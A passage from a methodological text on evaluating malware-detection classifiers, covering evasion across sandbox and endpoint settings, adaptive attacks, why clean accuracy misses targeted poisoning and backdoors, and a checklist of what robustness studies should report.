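| Endpoint, endpoint | 49% | 44.1% | 34.3% |

In the sandbox, a defence that cuts attack success from 30% to 10% preserves 19 percentage points of detection. On endpoints, the same defence preserves only 3.4 points for the sandbox-trained model. Even a perfect defence would leave that model with a detection rate of 17%, half that of an undefended endpoint-trained model under the stronger attack. The drop in detection between sandbox and endpoint can therefore outweigh any gain from a defence against evasion.

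The calculation assumes that attacks succeed equally often in both settings. They may succeed more often on endpoints if the detected malware there lies closer to the threshold, or less often if variation between computers disrupts the attacker's changes.

### Attacks designed for the defence

The choice of attack can matter more than any of these settings. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is complete, so any later change to the defence requires a new attack. The paper compares this final attack to a test set, which also loses its value once developers have tuned a model to it.

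An evaluation that includes an adaptive attack can still be unsound. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from general machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had tested adaptive attacks, yet the team got around every defence with well-known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused, unchanged, an attack that broke an earlier defence. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, so the team concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

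Comparing white-box and black-box success rates can reveal a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to succeed more often, since direct access to the model gives the attacker more information. In the tests of sequence squeezing and of Kouzemtchenko's distilled network, white-box attacks succeeded far less often than black-box ones, so the low white-box success rates reflect weak attacks more than strong defences.

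The attack by Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft passes one check, because ranking features by the Jacobian worked better than choosing them at random. But they don't describe any black-box or transfer attack on their ensembles.

### Why clean accuracy can't reveal targeted poisoning

A targeted poisoning attack changes the verdict on one program, which is probably not in the test set. Even if it is, a successful attack adds only one error, which would be easy to miss among the roughly 6,600 that Microsoft's one-layer network made on its 580,756 test files.

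Backdoors are similarly hard to find with ordinary test files. If a share *p* of files triggers the error, the chance that *n* random files include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Their example is about robustness testing in general, but it also applies to a backdoor triggered by a rare pattern. The attacker can add the pattern to every piece of malware, even though it hardly ever occurs in the test set.

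Poisoning can even raise the measured accuracy if the evaluator splits the data into training and test sets after the attack. Some poisoned samples then end up in the test set with their false labels, and the model's predictions are scored as correct when they match those labels. The test files therefore need labels from a source that the attacker could not influence.

To measure a targeted attack, an evaluator has to choose targets, add poison, retrain the model and test it on those targets. Repeating this at several poison rates gives a curve like the one for evasion budgets. The evaluator also needs a model trained without poison for comparison, and several training runs, because scores at a low FPR can vary widely between runs. The evaluator should report the amount of poison both per target and in total, because the two figures were very different in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

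### What to report

Omissions of this kind are common. Arp and colleagues found at least three of their ten pitfalls in every paper they reviewed, and the papers discussed only 22% of these cases. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends their advice, alongside older guidance that researchers running malware experiments should be open about what they executed.

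The table lists the minimum that a reader needs to interpret a robustness figure, with the Microsoft experiment as an example. A complete table doesn't mean that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their much longer checklist.

| Item | What to state | Stokes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data dates | When the files first appeared, and the date that separates training from test data | Random split, no dates |
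| FPR | The FPR for both detection and attack success, and the number of benign test programs | Target of 0.01%, but no stated threshold for the attacks |
| Attacker knowledge | Access to parameters, features, training data, scores or verdicts | All parameters and thresholds |
| Budget | Success at each number of changes, well beyond the first few | Up to 20 changes |
| Re-execution of samples | The share of altered programs that still run, do their work and evade detection | None, altered vectors only |
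| Adaptive attack | How the attack takes account of the defence, and which other attacks failed | No stated method for attacking the vote |
| Poison rate | Poisoned samples per target and in total, as counts and as shares of the training data | No poisoning test |
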